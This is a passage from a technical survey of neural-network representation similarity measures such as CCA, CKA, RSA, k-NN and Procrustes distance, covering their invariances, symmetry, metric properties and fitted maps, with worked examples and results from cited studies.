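SVCCA ignores an invertible linear map when the retained principal components still span the same space after the map, as Kornblith and colleagues point out. PWCCA, or projection-weighted CCA, averages the canonical correlations, weighting each one by how much its direction contributes to the original activations. Each weight is a sum over all the units, so reordering the units can't change the weights, although Klabunde and colleagues mark PWCCA as sensitive to unit order.

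The row for RSA depends on the choice of distance. With Euclidean distances, the score depends only on the two Gram matrices, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves, so rotations don't change it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues originally used Pearson's correlation across units to compare two inputs. Both rotation and translation can change this correlation, although Klabunde and colleagues list it as unaffected by either. For example, two inputs with activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a correlation of −0.5. Adding 2 to the third unit for both inputs raises the correlation to 0.5, and rotating the original pair to (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6 makes it 0.

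### Scale invariance comes from normalising

Linear CKA is scale-invariant because it is normalised. Multiplying X by 10 multiplies its covariances with Y by 10, so the numerator, ‖XᵀY‖², grows a hundredfold, from 400 to 40,000 for the four points. The score stays at 0.62 because ‖XᵀX‖ in the denominator also grows a hundredfold. Yoon and colleagues say that their four measures are scale-invariant because they rest on second-order statistics, but those statistics change with scale, as the covariances here do. They give the correct explanation when they write out the formula for CKA. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) also says that the normalisation adds the invariance.

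CKA is scale-invariant because of its denominator, not because it uses second-order statistics. HSIC, which is CKA without the denominator, uses the same statistics, but its value changes when a representation is rescaled. Mutual k-NN is scale-invariant without using second-order statistics, because multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change each input's nearest neighbours.

Measures remove scale in different ways. CCA rescales every direction to equal variance. RSA uses the correlation between the two lists of distances, which doesn't depend on the scale of either list. For Procrustes distance, the researcher has to divide each representation by its Frobenius norm first. Without that step, the distance from X to 10X is 40.2, ten times the distance from X to Y, even though X and 10X differ only in scale.

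CKA with an RBF kernel can depend on scale despite its denominator. If the bandwidth σ is fixed, multiplying all activations by five has the same effect as dividing σ by five. In the previous section, reducing σ this way raised the score for x and x² from 0.26 to 0.71. As Kornblith and colleagues note, setting σ to a fraction of the median distance avoids this dependence, because the median scales with the activations.

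The choice of divisor also matters. In *Normalized Space Alignment*, Ebadulla, Gulati and Singh (2024) propose a measure whose global part averages the differences between two networks' tables of distances between inputs. They first divide each table by the largest distance of any input from the origin, so a single input sets the scale. If that input moves to ten times the previous maximum, the normalised distances among the others shrink to a tenth of their former values, even though those inputs haven't moved. Adding a constant to every input's activations also changes the divisor, so the formula as it stands ignores translations only if the data are centred first.

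### Rescaling everything and rescaling one unit

Unlike isotropic scaling, rescaling units separately, for instance by 1 and 3, changes the shape of the cloud of points. This affects CKA but not CCA. In *Revisit Similarity of Neural Network Representations From Graph Perspective*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) confuse the two kinds of scaling. They call for invariance to isotropic scaling but explain it as invariance to rescaling individual features.

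Kornblith and colleagues want a measure to ignore orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling, which multiplies every axis by the same number, but not all invertible linear transformations. They point out that a measure that also ignored separate rescaling of each axis would ignore every invertible linear transformation. This follows from the singular value decomposition, which writes any invertible matrix as A = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S multiplies each axis by a positive number. Applying A therefore means applying an orthogonal transformation, rescaling each axis, and applying another orthogonal transformation, and the measure would ignore all three steps.

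One argument for ignoring separate rescaling is that it can leave a network's function unchanged. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. If we triple a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias, and divide its outgoing weights by three, its activations triple but the network computes the same function. Suppose the original network's activations in that layer are the four points X, shifted to be positive. The rescaled network's activations are then Y with a different shift, and linear CKA between the two is 0.62, even though both networks give the same output for every input.

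Klabunde and colleagues describe work by Godfrey and colleagues that identifies all the symmetries of this kind. For ReLU, they are permutations combined with positive rescaling of each unit. One reason rotations are excluded is that they can produce negative activations, which a ReLU layer cannot. Godfrey and colleagues built versions of CKA and Procrustes distance that ignore exactly these symmetries. If the aim is to ignore exactly the changes that a ReLU layer's own weights can absorb, the usual choice of ignoring rotations and isotropic scaling is too permissive about rotations and too strict about rescaling individual units.

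The separate scales of units can also carry information that is consistent across networks. Kornblith and colleagues compared ten Transformers trained to translate English into German, which alternate between self-attention and feed-forward sublayers. One step in each sublayer multiplies every unit by a learned factor. CCA ignores this rescaling, so its scores are identical before and after the step. Linear CKA identified the corresponding sublayer in another network 78.6% of the time before the step and 95.6% of the time after it. After the step, CKA also showed that sublayers of the same type resembled each other more than sublayers of the other type, which the other measures did not show. The learned factors evidently differ between the two types in a way that recurs across networks.

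### When size carries information

The word "scale" can mean the overall size of a representation or its relative size along different directions. CKA ignores overall size but is sensitive to relative size. *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data* (2023) cites the importance of scale as a reason to prefer linear CKA to measures based on CCA, then notes that CKA is invariant to isotropic scaling. Both statements are right, but a reader could easily conclude that CKA is sensitive to the overall size of a layer's output, which it isn't.

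The overall size of the activations matters when something downstream has a fixed scale. Harvey and colleagues give the example of a noisy readout. If the readout's weights and noise variance stay the same, tripling the activations multiplies the variance of the signal by nine and leaves the noise unchanged. A neuroscientist asking whether attention strengthens a brain area's response would want a measure that is sensitive to overall size, such as Procrustes distance without normalisation. Overall size is usually irrelevant when comparing a language model with an image model, because their activations have no common unit.

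Cosine similarity discards the length of each input's vector, as does dividing each row by its norm. Chen and colleagues compare inputs by cosine because, they argue, amplitude does not determine performance, since binary networks, which restrict their values to two levels, can also be accurate. This shows that some networks can do without amplitude, but amplitude may still carry information in a network that was free to use it. For example, if a network represents a faint and a vivid picture of the same object as (1, 0) and (10, 0), the cosine between them is 1 and the difference between the pictures is lost.

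### Invariances that preprocessing adds

Much of a measure's invariance comes from preprocessing steps that researchers treat as routine, so two studies that both report "mutual k-NN" or "Procrustes" may be ignoring different changes to a representation. Huh and colleagues list symmetric, global, ordinal and batchable as the properties of their measures, but not invariance or preprocessing. Yoon and colleagues' comparison table mentions invariance only in its short description of CKA.

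Centring, or subtracting each unit's mean, makes a measure ignore translations. This matters most before taking cosines. Two inputs at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a cosine of −1, but adding 10 to the first unit moves them to (11, 0) and (9, 0), where their cosine is 1. Mutual k-NN with cosine similarity can therefore give different results with and without centring.

Dividing each row by its norm removes a different scale factor for each input. None of the six groups includes this operation, because each group applies the same transformation to every input. Row normalisation also removes overall scale. GULP, which compares ridge regressions fitted to the two representations, gets its scale invariance this way. Its penalty λ is fixed, so without row normalisation, multiplying the activations by 10 would weaken the penalty's effect and change the score.

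Standardising each unit to unit variance before computing CKA makes the measure ignore the scale of each unit but no longer ignore rotations. Standardising makes X and Y identical, which raises their CKA from 0.62 to 1. If we first rotate Y by 45 degrees, its two units already have equal variance, so standardising doesn't change its shape, and its CKA with the standardised X is 0.93.

Clipping replaces activations beyond some threshold with the threshold itself, so the score no longer depends on how extreme an outlier is. This gives some protection against the kind of change that drove CKA towards zero in Davari and colleagues' experiments, which moved the representations of some inputs. But clipping acts on each unit separately, so rotating the representation first can change which values are clipped. A threshold fixed in advance also breaks invariance to isotropic scaling, which can be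 preserved by setting the threshold at a percentile of each representation's own activations.

Reducing dimensions has a similar effect. Yoon and colleagues cut each representation to 10 dimensions before computing CKA and CKNNA, so any change confined to the discarded dimensions does not affect their scores.

In convolutional networks, the changes a measure ignores also depend on how the researcher arranges the activations in a matrix. A convolutional layer produces a grid of positions with several channels at each. If each combination of position and channel is a column, a rotation-invariant measure ignores any scrambling of the positions that is the same for all images. Klabunde and colleagues describe an alternative that gives each position in each image its own row, so that only channels can mix. This layout requires the two grids being compared to be the same size.

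### Why rotations but not every linear map

Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA, argued that a measure should be invariant to all invertible linear maps. If X is one layer's representation, the next layer computes f(XW + β), where W holds its weights, β holds its biases, and f is a nonlinear function. For any invertible matrix A, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the output, and so the network's behaviour, unchanged because A and A⁻¹ cancel.

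Kornblith and colleagues' first objection was a proof that any measure with this invariance gives the same score to every full-rank representation at least as wide as the number of inputs. Suppose X and Y each have n rows, p ≥ n columns and rank n. We can add p − n rows to X to make an invertible square matrix X′, and do the same for Y to get Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible and X′A = Y′, so the first n rows give XA = Y. A measure that ignores multiplication by an invertible matrix must therefore give X and Y the same score against any third representation.

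The responses of two units to three inputs can be drawn as a triangle in a plane. An affine map can turn any triangle into any other, so CCA gives every pair of triangles a score of 1, however different their shapes. Centring lowers the maximum rank by one, so with n inputs and centred data, this problem starts at a width of n − 1 units. Some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images, so no available dataset would be large enough to avoid it.

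The theorem limits where one can use such measures. It does not show that their invariance is wrong, since a study with 50,000 inputs and 500 units is well outside its conditions. Fitted maps can inflate scores even in that study, through overfitting. Kornblith and colleagues' other argument, about training, applies at any width.

Gradient descent learns fastest along directions of high variance. If a linear readout starts with zero weights and reduces its squared error in small steps of size η, each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction by 1 − ηλ, where λ is that direction's eigenvalue. For X the eigenvalues are 16 and 4, so with η = 0.02, five steps leave 15% of the error along the first axis and 66% along the second. For Y they are 16 and 36, and the same steps leave 15% and 0.2%. A learner that stops early would therefore learn different things from the two representations,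 although one with unlimited training could extract the same information from both. Rotating X changes none of these numbers, because the errors depend only on XXᵀ.

Kornblith and colleagues extend the point to nonlinear networks whose random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Training such a network on rotated activations gives the same distribution of outcomes as training it on the original ones, but training it on activations transformed by an arbitrary linear map would not. They conclude that a measure should ignore orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling, but not invertible linear maps in general.

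The argument about training is a good one for studies of how layers learn from one another, but it is weaker for a trained network, whose later layers have already adapted to the scale of their inputs. Even so, Chen and colleagues later presented the three conditions as marks of a good similarity measure, and Ebadulla and colleagues called them necessary and proved that their own measure satisfies them. Kornblith and colleagues were more cautious, calling similarity measurement an ill-defined problem because it isn't clear which aspects of a representation to compare.

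### The layer-matching test of 2019

The layer-matching experiment from the previous section did much to spread the new view. It checks whether a layer's most similar layer in another network is the one in the same position. Kornblith and colleagues ran it on ten-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They left out the output layer, so a random guess among the other nine would be right about 11% of the time.

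| Measure | Layers matched correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.8 of the median distance | 99.3 |

HSIC and CKA differ only in normalisation, so the gap between their results shows the effect of normalising. Without it, a layer with large activations can score as the most similar in every comparison, whatever the geometry of its representation. The gap between CCA and CKA is harder to explain. Mean CCA did much worse than guessing, so it was systematically picking the wrong layers, and the large differences in width between layers in these networks may be the reason.

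On the Transformers, whose layers all have the same width, mean squared canonical correlation (a CCA measure) did about as well as linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues used 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words) as inputs and took activations at four points within each sublayer. Every measure beat chance. The CCA measure matched 87.8%, 87.8%, 95.3% and 95.2% of sublayers correctly at the four points, against 78.6%, 95.6%, 86.0% and 73.6% for linear CKA, so it was ahead at three of them. The Transformer results alone would be weak evidence against linear invariance.

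Chen and colleagues repeated the layer-matching test in 2021 on three convolutional network designs, using 500 images. Their measure links each image only to the images most similar to it by cosine similarity, then compares the two resulting graphs. It matched layers better than linear CKA, although both measures are unaffected by rotations and isotropic scaling and change under other linear maps. Measures that meet all three conditions can therefore still differ in how well they match layers. Klabunde and colleagues reviewed several studies that ran layer-matching tests and found no measure that consistently did best.

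### More invariance for readouts, less for single units

Some questions do call for invariance to all linear maps. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a linear classifier could extract the same categories from two layers, given enough data and no limit on its weights. Tripling a unit's activation doesn't change what such a classifier can extract, so the measure should ignore it. In Harvey and colleagues' framework, CCA compares linear readouts without penalizing large weights, while CKA includes such a penalty.

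A measure can also discount differences in variance only partly. Harvey and colleagues describe penalties of the form (1 − α)C + αI, where C is the covariance matrix. Setting α = 0 gives the same comparison as CCA, α = 1 gives the same comparison as linear CKA, and values in between give a partial discount. But the researcher has to choose α, and Kornblith and colleagues rejected a similar scheme for exploratory work because its settings make "similarity" harder to interpret.

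For questions about single units, a measure should ignore fewer changes than CKA does. A rotation mixes every unit with the others, so a measure that ignores rotations can't show whether two networks both have a unit that responds to faces. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) criticises neuroscience studies on these grounds for relying on RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance, which compare what can be read out of a population rather than how the population is organised. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations whose axes have assigned meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". The axes would lose those meanings if the representation were rotated.

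Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a measure for such cases. They start from the one-to-one matching distance, which has the same form as Procrustes distance but searches only over permutations:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YP‖

One-to-one matching pairs each unit in one network with a unit in the other so that their activations across the inputs agree as closely as possible. It requires both networks to have the same number of units. Khosla and Williams remove this limit by letting a unit divide its weight among several partners. Each of the p units in network X has weight 1/p, and each of the q units in network Y receives a total weight of 1/q. Their method multiplies the squared distance between two units' activations by the weight assigned to that pair, and chooses the weights that minimize the sum over all pairs. The soft matching distance is the square root of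 that minimum.

They also define a correlation version, which centres each unit and scales it to unit length. When both representations have the same number of units, it is the average correlation between matched units. It is 1 for X and Y, because tripling a unit doesn't change its correlations, and 0.67 for X and a copy of X rotated by 45 degrees. Linear CKA, by contrast, is 0.62 for the tripled unit and 1 for the rotation. The correlation version also ignores every change that a ReLU layer's weights can compensate for, since reordering units and multiplying each by a positive number don't change the matched correlations.

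Experiments can test whether single units deserve this attention. If training left a layer's axes in an arbitrary orientation, matched units in two networks would agree no better than they would after a random rotation. Khosla and Williams found that the responses of individual units recur across networks more than chance predicts, both in deep layers of artificial networks and in biological networks. Rotation-invariant measures therefore discard information that is consistent across networks.

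A study can also compute several measures with different invariances, as *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) does with soft matching, Procrustes comparison and linear prediction. Every permutation is an orthogonal transformation, so the one-to-one matching distance is never smaller than the Procrustes distance for the same two representations. For X and its rotated copy, the matching distance is 3.4 and the Procrustes distance is 0. Such a gap indicates that the two networks arrange the inputs in the same way but distribute information differently across their units.

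## Does a measure need to be symmetric, or a true distance?

A measure s is symmetric if s(X, Y) = s(Y, X) for every pair of representations X and Y. Yoon and colleagues, echoing Huh and colleagues, say loosely that a symmetric measure "treats the data points interchangeably", but symmetry is about swapping the two representations, not individual inputs. Swapping the same two inputs in both matrices leaves every measure discussed so far unchanged, even cycle k-NN, which is not symmetric.

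Yoon and colleagues' four measures are all symmetric, but a variant of a symmetric measure may not be. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* describes one such variant, PWCCA, which takes its weights from only one of the two representations. For X and its lopsided version Z from the first section, PWCCA gives 0.965 with X's weights and 0.962 with Z's.

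### Regression gives two answers

Linear regression shows the difference more clearly. Let X again have the four points (±2, ±1), and let Y keep only the first coordinate, ±2. Regression predicts Y from X perfectly (R² = 1), because Y is one of X's columns. Predicting X from Y recovers the first column of X and nothing of the second. The first column accounts for 16 of the 20 in X's total sum of squares, so R² is 0.8. Linear CKA is 256/(√272 × 16), or about 0.97, in both directions.

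The R² of 1 means that a linear map can reconstruct everything in Y from X, and the R² of 0.8 means that a linear map from Y can reconstruct 80% of X's variance. The CKA score shows that the inner products between inputs are very similar in the two networks, since the missing coordinate has little variance. It doesn't show which network lacks that coordinate.

In the notation used earlier for principal components, the R² for predicting X from Y is

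R²(Y → X) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ

Regression uses the same overlaps between directions as CCA and CKA, but it weights them by the eigenvalues of the predicted representation alone, so swapping X and Y changes the result.

The result also depends on how a study averages R² across units. The figure of 0.8 comes from pooling the variance of both units, whereas averaging their separate R² values, 1 and 0, gives 0.5.

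### When neither network comes first

Symmetry makes sense when the networks being compared are peers, such as copies of one design with different starting weights. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues computed the distance between every pair of networks, once with SVCCA and once with CKA. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places the networks on a plane so that the distances between them match the computed distances as closely as possible. Under both measures, the networks grouped by architecture.

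An asymmetric measure gives two scores for each pair of networks. Two points on a plane have only one distance between them, so an analyst would have to combine the scores before plotting the networks. A symmetric measure also halves the number of scores to compute, from 9,900 to 4,950 for 100 networks.

### When one network has to predict the other

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) lists "symmetric or directional" among the choices in measuring alignment. One use it describes is validating one system as a model of another, where the two systems have different roles. A neuroscientist testing whether an image model accounts for brain recordings usually fits a regression from the model's units to the recorded neurons. A good score shows that the model contains what the neurons contain, but the model may also contain a great deal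 that the neurons don't, as X does in the example.

Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, therefore also predicted the model's units from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a region of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects. Predictions between models and brains were asymmetric, while predictions from one monkey to another were symmetric. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the asymmetry reflects a real mismatch, and they used the reverse scores to separate units that the model shares with the brain from units that it doesn't. But a reverse score can also be low because electrodes reach only a small sample of neurons and may miss features that the brain does have. The symmetry between monkeys doesn't rule this out, because two monkeys sampled equally sparsely would still predict each other equally well. Researchers should match the number of predictors in the two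 directions before attributing a gap to the model.

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) gives a different reason for testing both directions. If responses can be mapped between any two animals of a species in either direction, then a model that resembles another animal of that species should also map to and from each animal's responses.

*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) averages explained variance over neurons in one direction and over model units in the other, then combines the two results:

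BPI = 2 R_fwd R_rev / (R_fwd + R_rev)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. If X were the model and Y the brain, the forward score would be 1, the reverse score 0.5 and the combined score 0.67. The combined score is symmetric again, so a study that reports it should also report the forward and reverse scores.

### Whether one representation contains another

Information imbalance tests for containment without fitting a map. For each input, one finds its nearest neighbour in X and looks up that neighbour's rank in Y, where rank 1 is the closest:

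Δ(X → Y) = (2/n) × average rank in Y of the nearest neighbour in X

If X predicts Y's neighbourhoods perfectly, every rank is 1 and Δ is close to 0. If the two are unrelated, the average rank is about n/2 and Δ is about 1. Suppose one representation of many cities records latitude and longitude, and another records only latitude. Cities that are neighbours on the map have similar latitudes, so Δ is low from the first to the second. Two cities at the same latitude can be an ocean apart, so Δ is much higher from the second to the first. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) takes a value near 0 in one direction and near 1 in the other to mean that one representation contains the other. Even when one does contain the other, the higher value will often be below 1, because knowing the latitude still narrows down where a city is.

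*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) uses information imbalance to study how well each layer of a language model predicts the first, next and last layers. It also finds an asymmetric relation between the Llama models and the older Pythia and OPT families. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) applies the measure to translated sentences and to images with captions. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes that information imbalance, like CKA, is unaffected by rotations and isotropic scaling, so an asymmetric measure can still have these invariances.

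An asymmetry in prediction doesn't reveal which representation produced the other. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) gives a counterexample with two successive layers. The first holds (x, 0), where x follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the second holds (x, M(x² − 1)). The second layer is computed entirely from the first. Yet linear regression predicts the first from the second with R² = 1, and predicts the second from the first with R² = 1/(1 + 2M²), which is 1/3 for M = 1. The second score is lower because a linear predictor can't produce the squared term. A predictor that could would score 1 in both directions, so the asymmetry comes from the choice of predictor.

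### Are other models moving towards language?

Cycle k-NN is the only asymmetric measure in Huh and colleagues' table. For each input i, it finds the k nearest neighbours in Y, then searches X for the k nearest neighbours of each of those. The score is the share of inputs for which at least one of the searches in X returns i, and it can change if the first step is in X instead. Because one such search is enough, scores can easily be higher than with mutual k-NN, although *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes cycle k-NN as the stricter criterion.

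In *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) used the asymmetry to study which kind of model is converging on which. They compared 58 models of language, images and 3D point clouds, with k = 10. For images and language, the average score was 0.577 when the first step was in the language model and 0.566 when it was in the vision model. Starting in the language model gave the higher score in 530 of the 638 vision–language pairs. For point clouds and language, the average was 0.628 starting in the language model and 0.598 starting in the point cloud model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language is the "attractor" that other representations move towards.

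The evidence doesn't support movement, because the scores are for finished models and the gap didn't vary with model size across models ranging from 5.7 million to 72 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also found in synthetic data that a difference in how tightly the points cluster is enough to produce the asymmetry.

The formula used by Zhang and colleagues limits what the gap can mean. Suppose a trip goes from i to j in Y and back to i in X. In the reverse comparison, the trip from j to i in X and back to j in Y also succeeds, so both comparisons contain the same successful trips. If we describe each trip by its original direction, one comparison counts the distinct starting points and the other counts the distinct midpoints. A gap appears when several trips share a midpoint, for instance because Y has hubs, which are inputs that are near neighbours of many others. With k = 1, no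 two trips can share a starting point or a midpoint, so the formula must give equal scores. Yet Zhang and colleagues report a gap of the same sign at every k they tried, including 1.

### Why 1 − CKA is not a true distance

Symmetry is one of three conditions for a proper metric. The distance must also be zero only for representations that count as equivalent, and it must obey the triangle inequality:

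d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

Researchers often turn a similarity score into a distance by subtracting it from 1. For CKA, this distance can violate the triangle inequality. In one example, there are four inputs at (±1, ±1), and representation A holds only the first coordinate, B holds both, and C holds only the second. The centred Gram matrices of A and B are at an angle of 45 degrees, as are those of B and C, while those of A and C are at 90 degrees. CKA is the cosine of this angle, so 1 − CKA is 0.29 between A and B, 0.29 between B and C, and 1 between A and C. The first two distances add up to about 0.59, which is less than the direct distance from A to C.

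This matters for clustering because an algorithm may group A with B and B with C on the assumption that A and C can't be far apart, but here A and C have nothing in common. Fast nearest-neighbour searches also rely on the inequality. If a new network is 2 away from network P, and P is 10 away from Q, then the new network must be at least 8 away from Q, so the search can skip Q. With 1 − CKA, the search might skip the nearest network.

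Taking the arccosine of CKA fixes the problem, because it turns the score back into an angle, and angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality. In the example, 45° + 45° = 90°, so the inequality holds. The same fix works for RSA, since a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists after their means are subtracted. Mutual k-NN doesn't need this fix, because one minus the score is proportional to the number of neighbours on which the two networks differ, and such counts obey the inequality.

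### Generalized shape metrics

Williams and colleagues, in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, give a general recipe for building proper metrics. First, one brings all the representations to the same width, by keeping a fixed number of principal components or adding columns of zeros. Next, one chooses a set G of permitted transformations. The distance is what remains after the best of them:

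d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YT‖ over all T in G

This is a proper metric if G is a group, meaning that one can combine or undo its transformations without leaving G, and if every transformation in G preserves distances. Undoing a transformation makes the comparison symmetric, because turning Y to fit X is then as good as turning X to fit Y. For the triangle inequality, let S be the best map of B onto A, and T the best map of C onto B. Applying T and then S carries C towards A, though perhaps not in the best way, so

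d(A, C) ≤ ‖A − CTS‖ ≤ ‖A − BS‖ + ‖BS − CTS‖ = d(A, B) + d(B, C)

The last step works because S preserves distances. Regression fails here because it allows every linear map, including ones that map a direction to zero. In the example with one missing coordinate, the remainder is 0 when predicting Y from X and 2 when predicting X from Y.

The recipe gives the one-to-one matching distance if G contains only reorderings of units, and the Procrustes distance if G contains all rotations and reflections. A version of CCA first rescales each representation so that all its directions have equal variance, then measures the angle that remains after the best rotation, which is the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation. A parameter α interpolates between this version (α = 0) and the Procrustes version (α = 1).

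A proper metric also makes the length of a path meaningful. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) uses shape metrics to treat a network's layers as points on a path and to find the shortest routes between them. Because a metric satisfies the triangle inequality, the steps from layer to layer add up to at least the direct distance from the first layer to the last.

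### What the repair changed in practice

Williams and colleagues looked for violations in recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain during a film clip, and in 2,000 convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. Their main test used 1 minus the Procrustes similarity, which they describe as fully regularised CCA. In this test, 17 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions had at least one violation, as did 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of networks at the first layer. One minus the Spearman version of RSA produced violations for 14 pairs of brain regions.

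Using 1 minus the cosine as a distance is more likely to violate the triangle inequality when many networks are alike, because for small angles it grows with the square of the angle. If three networks lie in a row, 10 degrees apart, the distance between neighbors is 0.015, but the distance between the two ends is 0.060, which is more than the 0.030 the two steps add up to. Using the angle instead produced a cluster tree of brain regions that was about 85% similar to the original tree.

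Many statistical tools need distances that fit in ordinary flat space, which is a stronger requirement than the triangle inequality. Williams and colleagues therefore gave each network or region a position in 20 dimensions. For 95% of the distances, the resulting error was within about 5% for the brain regions and 10% for the networks. Two dimensions, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues had used for their plots, distorted the distances badly. Regression on the 20-dimensional positions could predict where a region sits in the brain's anatomical hierarchy. It could also predict a network's test accuracy moderately well, even from the first layer, which has the same design in every network. These regressions used only the repaired distances, so they don't show how much the repair helped.

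A study that only ranks pairs of networks by similarity doesn't need a proper metric. Taking the arccosine of CKA scores turns them into angles but keeps the ranking, so if A is closer to B than to C under CKA, it is also closer by angle. Clustering methods that use only the order of the distances, such as single linkage, don't need a metric either. But Ward's method, which Williams and colleagues used for their trees, also depends on the sizes of the distances.

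Converting CKA scores to angles, by taking the arccosine, can also change which group of networks is more similar on average. If one group has two pairs of networks with CKA scores of 1 and 0.5, and another has two pairs that both score 0.8, the second group has the higher average score, at 0.8 against 0.75, but the first has the smaller average angle, at 30 degrees against 37.

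## Should the measure fit a map between the representations or compare them as they are?

Yoon and colleagues call CCA and SVCCA "data-driven" because these measures fit projections before scoring similarity. They call CKA and CKNNA "canonical" because these measures score the representations as they are.

Harvey and colleagues put the fitted measures into one general form. The researcher chooses which maps to permit for each representation, and then finds the pair of maps that brings the two closest together:

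minimise d(g(X), h(Y)) over all permitted g and h

If g can be any linear map and h must leave Y unchanged, fitting g is linear regression. CCA lets both g and h be linear maps but requires the mapped dimensions of each representation to be uncorrelated and have equal, nonzero variance. Without that requirement, both maps could send every input to zero, and the outputs would match perfectly.

### SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

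CCA gives equal weight to every direction, including directions that hardly vary. SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) are two attempts to correct this.

SVCCA removes low-variance directions before fitting by keeping only enough principal components to explain 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on those components and averages the correlations. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, found evidence that a layer needs few of its directions. They trained two copies of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, applied SVCCA to a layer of 512 units, and projected the layer's output onto the leading directions SVCCA found. With 25 directions, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512. When they instead kept random units or the most active ones, the network needed far more of them to be as accurate.

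The choice of a 99% threshold can change the SVCCA score. For example, X and its lopsided version Z from the first section have canonical correlations of 1 and 0.894. At 99%, SVCCA keeps both axes and gives 0.95, the same as CCA, but at 75% it keeps only the first axis of each and gives 1. The threshold also makes SVCCA slightly sensitive to rescaling. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit, which has no effect on CCA. But Raghu and colleagues found SVCCA scores just below 1 between representations before and after batch normalisation, because the rescaling changes which directions make up the 99%. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of thresholds in their layer-matching test and could not recover the order of the layers with any of them.

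PWCCA keeps all the directions but weights them. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio proposed it in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), after comparing layers during training with the same layers at the end. Many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had settled. The 100 directions that stabilised early stayed stable, while the 100 least stable kept drifting. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the drifting directions were probably noise, and that a plain mean of the correlations therefore understates how much two networks share.

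Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical direction in X, written as a list of n values scaled to unit length, and let xⱼ be the activations of unit j. The weight of hᵢ is the sum of its absolute inner products with all the units:

αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ·xⱼ| and PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

When X is compared with Z, the two canonical directions in X are its own axes. Their weights are 4 and 2 and their correlations are 1 and 0.894, so the PWCCA score is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.894)/6, or 0.965, as in the previous section. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the correlations and the inner products that make up the weights turns this formula into the R² of linear regression. For X and Z, R² is (16 × 1 + 4 × 0.8)/20, or 0.96, so a linear map from Z can reproduce 96% of X's variance.

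Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial data made of shared signal and unshared noise. As the share of noise dimensions grew, the plain mean fell sharply, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA hardly changed. They also trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and five with random labels. Using PWCCA, they found that the networks with true labels were more alike in their later layers. Plain CCA showed the same broad pattern but missed the rise in similarity among the true-label networks in the final two layers.

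### Regression, stitching and trained encoders

Klabunde and colleagues describe several variants of linear regression. One adds a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, so each unit is predicted from only a few units in the other network. ContraSim, one of the most flexible measures, trains a neural network to encode both representations in a common space, where matching inputs should lie close together and selected non-matching inputs should not. Its invariances depend on the training examples the researcher chooses.

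Model stitching fits the map to a task instead of to the other network's activations. A researcher takes the early layers of network A and the later layers of network B, freezes both, and trains a small layer to connect them. If the combined network performs about as well as the originals, B's later layers can use what A's early layers provide. Klabunde and colleagues class stitching as a functional measure because it compares outputs. It requires labels for the task and access to the internal layers of both networks.

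Stitching and regression can give different results. Suppose B's layer holds the four points X, while A's layer holds only their first coordinate. Regression from A to B gives an R² of 0.8, whichever coordinate B's later layers use. But the stitched network performs as well as B if those layers use only the first coordinate, and fails completely if they use only the second. A high stitching score is also ambiguous, because a connecting layer trained on labels can learn part of the task itself.

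Yoon and colleagues' work on aligning vision and language models shows how much the kind of map allowed affects how closely two representations can be matched. They trained several kinds of map between Gemma2 and DINOv2, then tested whether an image's embedding was closer to its correct caption than to a caption with some details swapped. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A linear projection was right 63.3% of the time, a nonlinear projection 68.6%, and a pair of autoencoders 80.2%. The autoencoders compress each embedding and are trained to reconstruct it as well as to match images with captions. Without the reconstruction term, they overfitted rapidly and scored 74.5%.

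### Fitted maps find similarity in noise

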